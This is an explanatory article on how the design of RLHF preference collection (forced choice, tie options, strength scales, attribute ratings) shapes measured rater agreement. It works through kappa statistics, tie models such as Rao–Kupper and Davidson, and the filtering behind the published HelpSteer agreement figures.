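# Ties, preference strength and multi-attribute ratings as evidence about rater disagreement

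## How raters compare model responses, and why they differ

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to compare the assistants' responses. A rater (many papers say "annotator" or "labeler") reads a prompt and a pair of responses to it, then says which response is better. Developers collect thousands or even millions of these judgments and use them to train language models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

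Raters often judge the same pair of responses differently. How much of that disagreement appears in the dataset depends partly on whether raters must pick a winner, can also choose a tie, use a graded scale, or score several attributes separately.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the procedure into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then uses people's comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how well people would like that response. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

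RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Human comparisons matter most for qualities that can't be checked this way, such as tone or level of detail, and these are also where reasonable people can disagree most.

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of responses A and B. Then

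P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. The function σ turns this gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Lambert notes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, that the single score has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste all at once.

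A figure of 73% can arise in two ways. Every rater may waver and pick A about 73 times in 100, or 73 raters in 100 may always pick A while the other 27 always pick B. The formula is the same for both populations. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) make a related point about a single person: Bradley–Terry and similar models reduce any indecision to random noise between two decisive answers.

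### Four ways to ask

Take a pair from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters on each. The prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response runs to 356 words and works through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The other takes 53 words and opens with the remark that it comes down to personal preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, use the pair as an example of raters disagreeing over length. A developer could put it to raters in any of four formats:

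- A forced choice requires the rater to name one response as better. "Which response is better, the long one or the short one?"
- A tie option adds an answer saying that neither response is better. "Which response is better, or are they about the same?" Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, has a button for this.
- A strength scale has graded answers that record how much better the chosen response is. "Is the short response slightly better, better, or much better than the long one, or the other way round?"
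- An attribute rating is a separate score or comparison on one quality. "How verbose is this response, from 0 (succinct) to 4 (verbose), given what the prompt asked for?"

The wording of the last question follows the guidelines that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published with *HelpSteer2*, an NVIDIA dataset. Its raters scored each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Forced choices, tie options and most strength scales are instead meant to measure one overall preference between the two responses.

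Real datasets mix these formats. Lambert describes a five-point strength scale with a tie in the middle, alongside the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and so makes raters favor one response. MultiPref's raters could declare a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score the attributes first and then choose among six graded answers, three in each direction, with no tie. For the later HelpSteer3, NVIDIA lists preference scores from −3 to 3, including 0.

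HelpSteer2-Preference also had a seventh answer, "Neither response is valid", for pairs in which both responses fail so badly that picking a winner is pointless. The researchers left these answers out of the data. A tie, by contrast, means that the rater finds the responses equally good or equally mediocre.

### Two votes each

Suppose the four raters face a forced choice on the necklace pair and split 2–2. Quite different judgments could have produced that split.

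Raters may split because they are indifferent, meaning that they have considered both responses and do not mind which is chosen. Without a tie button, an indifferent rater picks one anyway, and four such raters picking at random will split 2–2 three times in eight. Indifference is a state of the rater, whereas a near tie is a pair whose difference is too small for most raters to judge reliably. The two often go together, but a rater can be indifferent even when the difference is obvious. One necklace answer is almost seven times as long as the other, and a rater may still not care.

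Some evidence suggests that ties are more common when differences are small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Arena and found a median tie rate of 11.4% across model pairs with many votes, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. However, these margins are between models overall, and two models can also be closely matched because their users are evenly split between those who prefer one and those who prefer the other.

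An undecided rater cannot tell, or cannot settle, which response is better, which is different from finding them equal. Flanigan and Si illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley. Someone choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no real reason to favour either, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers has overwhelming reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si argue that if the question forces an answer, the second person may respond arbitrarily, and the record will look just like the first person's indifference. In a milder case, a rater comparing the necklace answers might want the long one because the buyer may know nothing about jewellery, want the short one because the question is so casual, and find no way to weigh these reasons against each other. Raters can also be undecided because they lack knowledge, and HelpSteer2 allowed for this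 with a "not confident/unsure" box beside the correctness score.

Raters also differ because they read the prompt differently. One rater takes the necklace question as a request for a verdict, another as a request for help with choosing. Zhang and colleagues give a starker example, in which the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response describes itself in character as a server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input, and both fit a fair reading of the prompt.

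Raters can also interpret the rating question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the difference.

Raters who read everything the same way may still perceive the same quality differently. One finds the 356-word answer wordy, while another finds it about right for somebody spending real money on a present. Raters may also agree about the text, seeing the long answer as both wordier and more complete, but want different things from it and so weight those two qualities differently.

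Different weights are the clearest source of conflict, in which raters hold stable preferences for opposite responses and would split the same way if asked again next week. (Flanigan and Si use "conflict" for opposing pulls within one person, which is a form of indecision.) Different readings and perceptions can also produce stable opposition, but a clearer prompt or a second look at the text might end it. There is no reason to expect either to end a difference in taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says that some tasks may have no single correct preference, since one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too verbose.

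Finally, raters may disagree because one of them was not paying attention. A natural check is to have the same rater judge the same pair again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at something close to this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. One rater scored a response that merely echoed the prompt at 47 and later at 1, and the 47 suggests that the rater did not read it properly. Scores can also change for reasons other than carelessness. Another rater scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this kind of answer a non-attitude, a response from someone with no real opinion, which is closer to indifference than to carelessness. They selected these cases because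 the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases illustrate the kinds of instability but are little evidence of how common each kind is.

Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of disagreements by hand, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in a response, which some raters may have missed or forgiven, played a part in 14% and 24%. These figures suggest that disagreement is not mostly due to careless errors by raters, but they rest on the researchers' reading of each pair, not on the raters' own explanations. The researchers had also excluded pairs on which every rater declared a tie or had only a slight preference, which probably removed many of the cases where raters were indifferent.

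### Why the cause matters

A developer can drop near ties with little harm to users, who would be served almost equally well by either response. HelpSteer2-Preference discarded the 22% of its pairs whose combined score rounded to zero, as when two raters slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. But the discarded pairs may well include some real, though mild, differences in taste, because raters were instructed to answer "slightly better" when a difference was "minor or a matter of personal preference".

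Conflict does more harm. If half of all users want the 53-word answer and half want the 356-word one, a model that always writes the same length serves half of its users worse. Discarding the necklace pair would not help much, because other pairs in the dataset will push the model towards one length or the other. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one response about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree. A language model trained on such scores learns to give all users the kind of response that one group prefers.

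When raters disagree because some of them made a factual error, the error should be corrected. If the long answer claimed that silver never tarnishes and two of four raters believed it, a fifth rater could settle the matter by looking it up, and nobody should preserve the 2–2 split as a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalised models may suit real differences in values, but that the question needs rewriting when raters understand "helpful" in different ways.

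Researchers draw the line between rater error and disagreement in different places. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out to model disagreement only where raters rank the two responses in the same order but grade them differently, as when one rater grades them "good" and "normal" and another grades them "good" and "bad". This definition excludes a 2–2 split over which response is better.

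Anyone who designs or reads such a collection therefore faces two questions about its format. One is how the format affects measured agreement, meaning how closely the raters' recorded answers match. Suppose four raters have no preference between the two responses in the necklace pair. If they must choose one and pick at random, any two of them agree half the time. If they have a tie option, all four can declare a tie and agree completely. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, a rater who finds two responses tied in all other respects should prefer the shorter one, so all four vote for the 53-word answer and agree completely on a preference that none of them holds.

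A forced choice on a single pair does not reveal why raters split, since four indifferent raters and two opposed camps can produce the same votes. A tie button would help separate those two cases, but raters who cannot decide would also use it. It also would not distinguish disagreements caused by differences in reading, perception or weighting.

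## Measuring agreement when the answer options differ

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same answer. Some of those matches happen by chance. Two raters guessing at random would match half the time on a forced choice, but only a third of the time if they could also answer with a tie.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Write p_o for raw agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Then

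κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always match and 0 when they match exactly as often as chance predicts. For each answer, the share of pairs on which the first rater gave it is multiplied by the share on which the second rater gave it, and p_e, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum of these products. The *cohen_kappa_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn estimates chance this way. The correction for chance can be large. If both raters choose the longer response 90% of the time, p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a raw agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.50.

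"Chance" therefore depends on how often raters use each answer, and that changes when the list of answers changes.

### One hundred pairs

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of responses. Both see that the first response is clearly better in 20 pairs and that the second is clearly better in another 20. Both are indifferent on the remaining 60.

When the raters must choose one of the two responses, they match on all 40 clear pairs. On the other 60 they choose at random and match on about 30, so raw agreement is 70%. Each rater picks the first response half the time overall, so chance agreement is p_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

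Suppose raters can also answer "tie", and that an indifferent rater does so half the time and otherwise tosses a coin as before. One half is a convenient number, and real raters have several reasons for using or avoiding ties. On each of the 60 pairs, a rater answers "tie" with probability 0.5 and names each response with probability 0.25. Two such raters match with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, or on 22.5 of the 60 pairs. Raw agreement is now 62.5%. Over all 100 pairs, each rater answers "tie" 30 times and names each response 35 times, so p_e = 0.30² + 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.335, and kappa = 0.29 / 0.665, or about 0.44.

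Raw agreement has fallen and kappa has risen, though nobody has changed their mind about anything.

An analyst might then drop every pair on which either rater voted for a tie. Both raters avoid the tie button on 15 of the 60 pairs, and their coin flips match on 7.5 of those on average. Adding the 40 clear pairs gives 47.5 matches in 55 pairs, so raw agreement is about 86% and kappa is about 0.73.

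The results depend heavily on how often indifferent raters press the button:

| How often indifferent raters answer "tie" | Raw agreement | Kappa | Raw agreement without tie-vote pairs | Kappa without tie-vote pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 0.40 | 70% | 0.40 |
| A quarter of the time | 61% | 0.36 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Half the time | 62.5% | 0.44 | 86% | 0.73 |
| Three quarters of the time | 76% | 0.62 | 96% | 0.91 |
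| Always | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

Raw agreement is lowest, at 60%, when indifferent raters use the tie button a third of the time, and it returns to the forced-choice figure only when they use it two thirds of the time. Raters who use a tie option only occasionally therefore look less consistent than they would without one.

Now suppose the 60 indifferent pairs are replaced with 60 pairs that divide raters into two equal camps wanting opposite responses, and two raters drawn at random judge each pair. The two come from the same camp, and so match, on about 30 of the 60 pairs, so a forced choice again gives 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.40. Adding a tie option doesn't change these figures, and neither does dropping pairs with tie votes, because nobody is indifferent about these pairs.

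The tie option separates the two populations (86% against 70% with tie votes removed), but only because all 60 pairs here are of one kind and every rater uses the tie button as assumed. A real dataset mixes indifference with conflict, and many mixtures could give any figure between those two.

The 70% depends on the raters changing from pair to pair. If the same two people judged all 100 pairs, they would agree on everything if they came from one camp and on only the 40 clear pairs if they came from opposite camps. The 70% is the average of those two cases. Large projects tend to measure only the average. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters, and any given few of them rarely judged the same items. Wang and colleagues cite this as their reason for using Cohen's kappa instead of statistics designed for more than two raters.

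### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches alike. On a strength scale, that makes "slightly better" against "much better" as bad as a flat contradiction. Weighted kappa gives each mismatch a penalty according to its size:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average penalty across the answers the raters gave to the same pairs. D_e is the average penalty expected if the same answers were matched at random. If every mismatch has a penalty of 1, the formula reduces to ordinary kappa. Linear weights make the penalty equal to the distance between two answers, and quadratic weights square that distance.

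*Weighted kappa* (2026), an online tutorial, gives an example with a three-step scale in which ordinary kappa is 0.78. Linear weights lower it to 0.76 because three times the raters chose opposite ends of the scale, one choosing "Rejects the idea" and the other "Takes up the idea". Squared weights would raise the penalty for each of those disagreements from 2 to 4 and leave the penalty for neighbouring answers at 1.

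In the 100-pair example, the choice of statistic matters more than the tie option did. Quadratic weighting places "tie" midway between the two responses, so a tie against a winner has a penalty of 1 and opposite winners have a penalty of 4. On the 60 indifferent pairs, with raters choosing "tie" half the time, the average penalty is 0.5 × 1 + 0.125 × 4 = 1.0, or 0.6 over all 100 pairs. Random matching would give an average of 0.42 × 1 + 0.245 × 4 = 1.4. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.57, compared with 0.44 for ordinary kappa. A forced choice has only two answers, so weighting doesn't change its kappa of 0.40. A team that switched from forced choice with ordinary kappa to a tie option with weighted kappa would see its score rise from 0.40 to 0.57 and might well conclude that its raters had improved.

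Strength scales bring a worse problem, because quadratic weights can give the same penalty to a disagreement about which response is better and a disagreement about how much better it is. HelpSteer2-Preference codes answers from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. Raters who answer −1 and +1 disagree about which response is better, while raters who answer +1 and +3 disagree only about the margin. Both pairs are 2 points apart, so quadratic weights give both a penalty of 4.

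If the software uses the category values, the penalty is 4 both for −1 versus +1 and for +1 versus +3. If it uses the rank of each category instead, the penalty for −1 versus +1 drops to 1, because no category lies between them. The penalty for +1 versus +3 stays at 4 because they are still two ranks apart. A disagreement about the direction of preference then counts a quarter as much as this disagreement about its strength.

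Two invented datasets each contain 100 pairs. In both, the raters give identical answers on 60 pairs, with those answers spread evenly over −3, −2, 2 and 3. The datasets differ only in the other 40 pairs.

| The other 40 pairs | Raters agree on the winner | Weighted kappa by value | Weighted kappa by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite slight preferences (−1 and +1) | 60% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Same winner, "slightly" against "much" | 100% | 0.86 | 0.79 |

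Raters who contradict each other on 40 pairs in 100 score higher by rank than raters who never contradict each other. Ordinary kappa on the winner alone is 0.20 for the first dataset and 1.00 for the second.

Software packages differ in how they measure the distance between answers. By default, scikit-learn builds its table from the answers that occur in the data and measures distance by position in that table. On a scale without a midpoint, the table has no 0, so −1 and +1 become neighbours. An analyst can prevent this by passing a full list of labels that includes 0. The Python function *cohens_kappa* in statsmodels numbers the categories 0, 1, 2 and so on unless the analyst supplies other values. The R function *wkappa* also uses row and column positions, but it makes a row for every whole number from the lowest answer to the highest, so an unused 0 keeps its place.

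Neither convention is simply correct. According to a handbook chapter from AgreeStat, ordinal answers have an order, but the differences between them may have no meaning. It is probably safest to report both how often raters agree on the winner and a weighted kappa, and to state the coding used for the kappa.

### Published figures and their filters

NVIDIA's HelpSteer papers and the *Diverging Preferences* study all report quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which makes their figures look comparable. They describe different things.

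| Dataset and stage | Answers compared | What the researchers had removed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness, initial collection | Scores from 0 to 4 for one response | Starting point | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness, after improvements | The same | All but the three closest scores; work by distrusted raters | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness, final | The same | Also pairs with a spread above 2 on either response | 0.791 |
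| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw | Preferences from −3 to 3, without 0 | "Neither response is valid" answers | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | The same | Also all but the three closest votes; spreads above 2 | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, final | The same | Also the 22% of pairs that average zero | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The same | All but the three closest votes; spreads above 2; pairs with any "neither" vote | 0.890 |
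| HelpSteer2, disagreements restored | Differences between two helpfulness scores | Nothing | 0.389 |
| MultiPref | Preferences with two strengths and a tie | Nothing | 0.268 |

HelpSteer2-Preference sent each pair to between three and five raters, kept the three votes closest to each other, and computed agreement on those. This rule deserves the most suspicion because it can produce high agreement from random votes. If five raters had to choose between two answers and all tossed coins instead of reading them, at least three votes would always match, so the three votes kept would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1.00.

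The same rule can remove disagreement from the data. If three raters answer +3 and two answer −3, the closest three votes are all +3, so the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous judgment that the second response is much better. If four raters split evenly between −2 and +2, the closest three votes have a spread of 4, which is too large, so the pair is dropped. If they split evenly between −1 and +1, the spread is small enough, but the average rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped from the training data at the next step.

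Wang and colleagues take the rise from 0.489 to 0.843 as evidence that removing outlying votes is an effective way to improve agreement, but a rule that selects votes for agreeing will almost inevitably raise agreement. The rise from 0.465 to 0.706 in HelpSteer2 is harder to interpret. Between the two measurements, Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines on awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, and had people review each annotation at least twice, so some of the gain is presumably real. But they also brought in two extra raters whenever the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, kept the closest three scores, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. By the end, they had discarded about half of all annotations.

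The filters were reasonable because the aim was to train a reward model on clean data. HelpSteer2 acknowledges that raters can differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings, which is partly why it set the cut-off at 2 points. But the final kappas describe only the data left after filtering, so they are little evidence of how much people disagreed over the original pairs.

The filters differ even within the HelpSteer family. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs, alongside 0.878 for the earlier preference dataset. The 0.890 includes pairs whose average rounds to zero. (Raters could not choose 0, so the zeros in HelpSteer3's published scores come from this rounding.) The 0.878 excludes those pairs, although the table lists it next to a count of 9,125 pairs that appears to include them. A closer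 comparison for 0.890 is therefore 0.843.

Kappa also depends on how widely raters spread their answers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa is 0.896 for the general subset and 0.857 for the multilingual subset, but the two groups of raters seem to have disagreed by about the same amount. The multilingual raters, who worked for a different vendor, gave scores closer to the middle, with a standard deviation of 1.70 against 2.04. When both raters use the scale in the same way, D_e is twice the variance of the answers, so the same disagreement lowers kappa more when the spread is narrower. The published figures imply an average squared gap between raters of about 0.87 in the general subset and 0.83 in the multilingual one. These estimates are rough because the published standard deviations seem to describe averaged scores, not single votes.

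Coherence in HelpSteer2 is a more extreme case. Its kappa rose from an initial 0.169 to a final 0.428, compared with final values of 0.793 for correctness, 0.548 for verbosity and 0.427 for complexity. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so the scores varied little. Based on the spread of the final scores, a disagreement of a given size lowers kappa nearly four times as much for coherence as for helpfulness. Raters may well have found coherence hard to define, too.

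The two unfiltered figures in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, who used the individual annotations. One is 0.389, for responses scored one at a time, and the other is 0.268, for a strength scale with a tie option. The prompts, responses, raters and units all differ, so the gap doesn't show that scoring responses one at a time produces more agreement. HelpSteer2's raters never compared the responses directly in this data. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one helpfulness score from the other to get a preference, and the 0.389 appears to describe those differences. Subtraction cancels out a rater's general generosity but combines the noise in two scores.

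The ranking also changes with the measure of disagreement. Excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, the same order as the kappas give. Counting only pairs where raters had significant preferences in both directions reverses the order, with 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. Even this comparison is approximate, because a "significant" preference was an explicit answer in MultiPref but a difference of at least 2 points in HelpSteer2.

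### The same material in different formats

To measure the effect of answer format, researchers need to keep the raters and the material the same. HelpSteer2 comes fairly close, because its raters scored the responses and then stated a preference. Before filtering, the stated preferences have a kappa of 0.489, compared with 0.389 for preferences inferred from score differences. The inferred scale includes a 0 for equal scores and the stated scale does not, which could account for some of the gap. Wang and colleagues also found that in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the combined preference still favoured one response. A five-point score evidently misses some differences that raters notice when comparing responses, though the forced choice may have produced some of these preferences.

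In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison, using paintings instead of model responses. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of Chinese painting, judged 150 works on five qualities. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings from the same category, with ties allowed. To measure agreement on the overall order, the researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and computed Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores.

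The experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on scores, but further tests that equalised the number of judgments still favoured comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also measured agreement on single judgments. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of the compared pairs, but the same score to only 5.7% of the paintings. These percentages are not directly comparable, because matching on one of three answers is easier than matching on one of five, and because one percentage counts pairs while the other counts paintings. When the researchers converted the scores into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs, unanimity rose from 5.7% to 28.7%, so well over half of the apparent gap came from the way of counting.

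Experts still agreed more on comparisons than on converted scores, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for converted scores. One likely reason is that they used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time while another did so 81% of the time. An expert who uses few of the scores creates many ties after conversion, whatever that expert thinks of the paintings. The advantage of comparisons in the rankings was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colouring, which suggests that comparing helps most where the standard is vague. "Helpfulness" is also vague, so the finding may carry over to chatbot responses, but the study did not test that. The experts had also seen every painting once before they began comparing.

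Adding a comparison to a scoring task can change the scores. Shi, Tjandra and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Audio*, evaluated systems that extract one sound from a recording, such as a barking dog. Raters heard two extracts side by side, scored each from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and then always had to choose the one they preferred. Shi and colleagues report that adding this choice improved agreement over both scores alone and comparisons alone, as measured by a chance-corrected statistic called Gwet's AC2, but they do not give the values. It also widened the gap between the two scores by about 0.15 points. Scoring the extracts side by side narrowed the confidence intervals on differences by up to 20% compared with scoring them separately. Each item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a comparison alone.

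The wider gaps may not be more accurate. A rater who expects a forced choice may separate two scores that would otherwise have been equal, and agreement would improve if raters tend to break near ties in the same way. Shi and colleagues similarly suspected, but did not test, that if the preference question appeared only after equal scores, raters would give unequal scores to skip it.

How ties are counted can affect measured agreement as much as the question does. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong language models agree with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other, but those figures count only votes that named a winner. On first-turn answers, two people agreed 81% of the time without ties and 63% of the time with ties included. Agreement expected from random answers also falls, from 50%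 to 33%, but this explains only part of the drop. Corrected for those baselines, agreement still falls from about 0.62 to about 0.45.

The same issue affects *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. About 30% of its 4,270 human comparisons were ties. An automated judge picked the same winner as the human in 72.4% of the decisive votes. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, depending on how close two automated scores had to be to count as a tie, and kappa was between 0.25 and 0.28. Fan and colleagues compare the 72.4% with a 59.1% rate of agreement between humans and conclude that the judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. But they describe the 59.1% as covering all 154 pairs that more than one person judged, and do not mention removing ties.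 If ties were included, the comparable figure for the judge is 51% to 53%, and humans agree with each other more often than the judge agrees with them.

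## Choosing between forced choice and a tie option

Wang and colleagues deliberately left an "equally good" option out of HelpSteer2-Preference, following Anthropic's early work and Meta's work on its Llama 2 models. They wanted to keep raters from staying neutral and make them look closely at even minor differences.

Raters may use a tie option to avoid comparing responses carefully. They can press "tie" after skimming both, and a supervisor will struggle to prove that the answer was wrong. Forcing a choice removes that option but doesn't prevent skimming, because picking a response at random is just as quick.

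### What a forced choice can add

A forced choice may also collect information that a tie would hide. Suppose a rater who would call a pair a tie still picks the better response 60% of the time when forced to choose. One such vote is weak evidence, but the majority of five is right 68% of the time and the majority of 25 about 85%. Few projects pay for 25 raters per pair, though a reward model can pool weak votes from many similar pairs.

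Some evidence suggests that small differences are worth recording. *From Individual to Common* (2026) introduces a dataset of pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ only subtly, on tasks with no checkable answer. Language models trained on these pairs did better than models trained on pairs with obvious gaps in quality. Judges' preferences on the subtle pairs were partly shared and partly individual, and models learned more from the shared part, given the same amount of data. A single forced vote on such a pair doesn't separate the shared part from the individual part.

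Experts in the Chinese painting study varied in how often they declared ties, from never to 25.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that experts with higher tie rates agreed less with the group, and suggest that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. That supports forcing a choice, but the lower agreement could also arise because frequent ties leave fewer wins and losses from which to build an expert's ranking, making it noisier even if every tie was honest. With 15 experts, the pattern could also reflect a few people's habits.

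### Guesses that look like preferences

A forced choice records guesses as preferences, and those guesses can favour the response in one position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the combined score favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Slight preferences account for most of that gap, at 18.5% against 14.8%. This could happen if raters who could barely tell the responses apart favoured the one they had just read, but Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The forced choice is probably not the main cause, because the helpfulness scores, which raters could set equal, also favoured the second response by a similar margin.

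*When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) argues that forced choices add harmful noise when the difference in quality between two options is too small for the labeler to detect, and finds many such pairs even in standard benchmarks. The study let labelers declare ties, sorted the ties into "both good" and "both bad", and trained language models with methods that use them. Training this way on labels from small AI models produced better results than training on forced choices by large AI models or human experts.

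The labelers that could declare ties in this headline comparison were AI models. Wang and colleagues feared something close to people choosing "tie" to finish early, which a small language model wouldn't do. The comparison also changes the labeler, the answer options and the training method together. It is good evidence that tie labels can be useful in training, but little evidence of how carefully people would use a tie button.

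Random labels on tied pairs can even help. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about another ICML paper, recommends adding them deliberately. The developer collects pairs of equal true value, then either picks each winner at random or includes the pair twice with opposite winners. A model trained on these labels learns to put less weight on irrelevant features that differ within the pairs, such as the length of two equally good answers.

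But the developer has to know which pairs are ties, and a forced choice doesn't record this. The labels must also be balanced, but raters who guess may favour the second response or the longer one.

In simulations of document ranking, *Low-Cost Preference Judgment via Ties* found that allowing ties can greatly reduce the number of judgments needed. The saving presumably comes from treating tied documents as interchangeable in later comparisons. It matters less when each prompt has only two responses than when people have to rank many items.

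### A tie model and the cost of tossing coins

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended it with one extra number, θ (theta), which sets how readily raters declare a tie:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ·e^(r_B))

P(B preferred) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + θ·e^(r_A))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

If θ is 1, ties never happen and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. If θ is 2, a response must be ahead by ln 2, or about 0.69, to have an even chance of winning outright.

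Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, consider raters who behave like this but have no tie option. They assume that a rater who would have declared a tie tosses a fair coin instead. Response A then receives its outright wins plus half the would-be ties, and a developer who fits Bradley–Terry to the recorded choices gets the wrong gap between the scores. The table shows the results for θ = 2, assuming unlimited data.

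| True score gap in A's favour | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | A chosen when coins settle ties | Gap learned by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 16% | 71% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 86% | 1.83 |

In general, if the true gap is g,

learned gap = g + ln[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g)) ].

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to g, so the learned gap is too small, although the better response still gets the higher score. The error never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²) / 2θ], which is 0.22 for θ = 2.

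The formula implies that small gaps shrink by a fraction equal to the square of the tie rate between equally scored responses. If that rate is 21%, roughly the rate for closely matched models on Arena, small gaps shrink by about 4%. They shrink by 11% if a third of these comparisons are ties, and by 44% if two thirds are.

These figures depend on the tie model, however. Zhao and colleagues used a different one, Davidson's, for their painting comparisons. It makes the probabilities of A, B and a tie proportional to e^(r_A), e^(r_B) and ν·e^((r_A + r_B)/2), where ν (nu) sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, equally scored responses again tie a third of the time, but breaking ties by coin toss shrinks small score gaps by a third instead of a ninth.

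Dropping tied votes also has different effects under the two models. Under Davidson's model, the remaining votes follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so the learned gap is correct. Under Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 2, dropping ties inflates a true gap of 1 to 1.31. Forced choices alone can't show which model is closer to the truth, because the models differ in how they treat ties, which forced choices don't record.

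Whether raters break ties at random matters more than which formula is used. If they follow Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 2 but settle every tie in favour of the shorter response, as in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, that response's log-odds of winning exceed its score advantage by 0.69 at every score gap. The shorter of two equally good responses would then get 67% of the votes.

A project could check the coin-toss assumption by letting raters declare a tie, then asking them to name a winner for each tied pair. Liu and colleagues describe this procedure to define their forced-choice data. In a real collection, the second answers would show whether raters were guessing. If well over half of those answers agree with raters who had a clear preference, the tie option was discarding real information, as supporters of forced choice suspect. If about half agree, recording a tie loses little.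 Raters might learn to avoid ties to skip the second question, and Shi and colleagues suspected the same problem with follow-up questions in their audio study.

Neither tie model handles disagreement between raters well. If raters form two equal camps with strong opposite preferences, the best-fitting single score gap is zero, where both models predict the most ties, even though nobody in either camp is indifferent. Both models also use one tie setting for every rater, which doesn't suit a group whose individual tie rates range from 0% to 25.7%.

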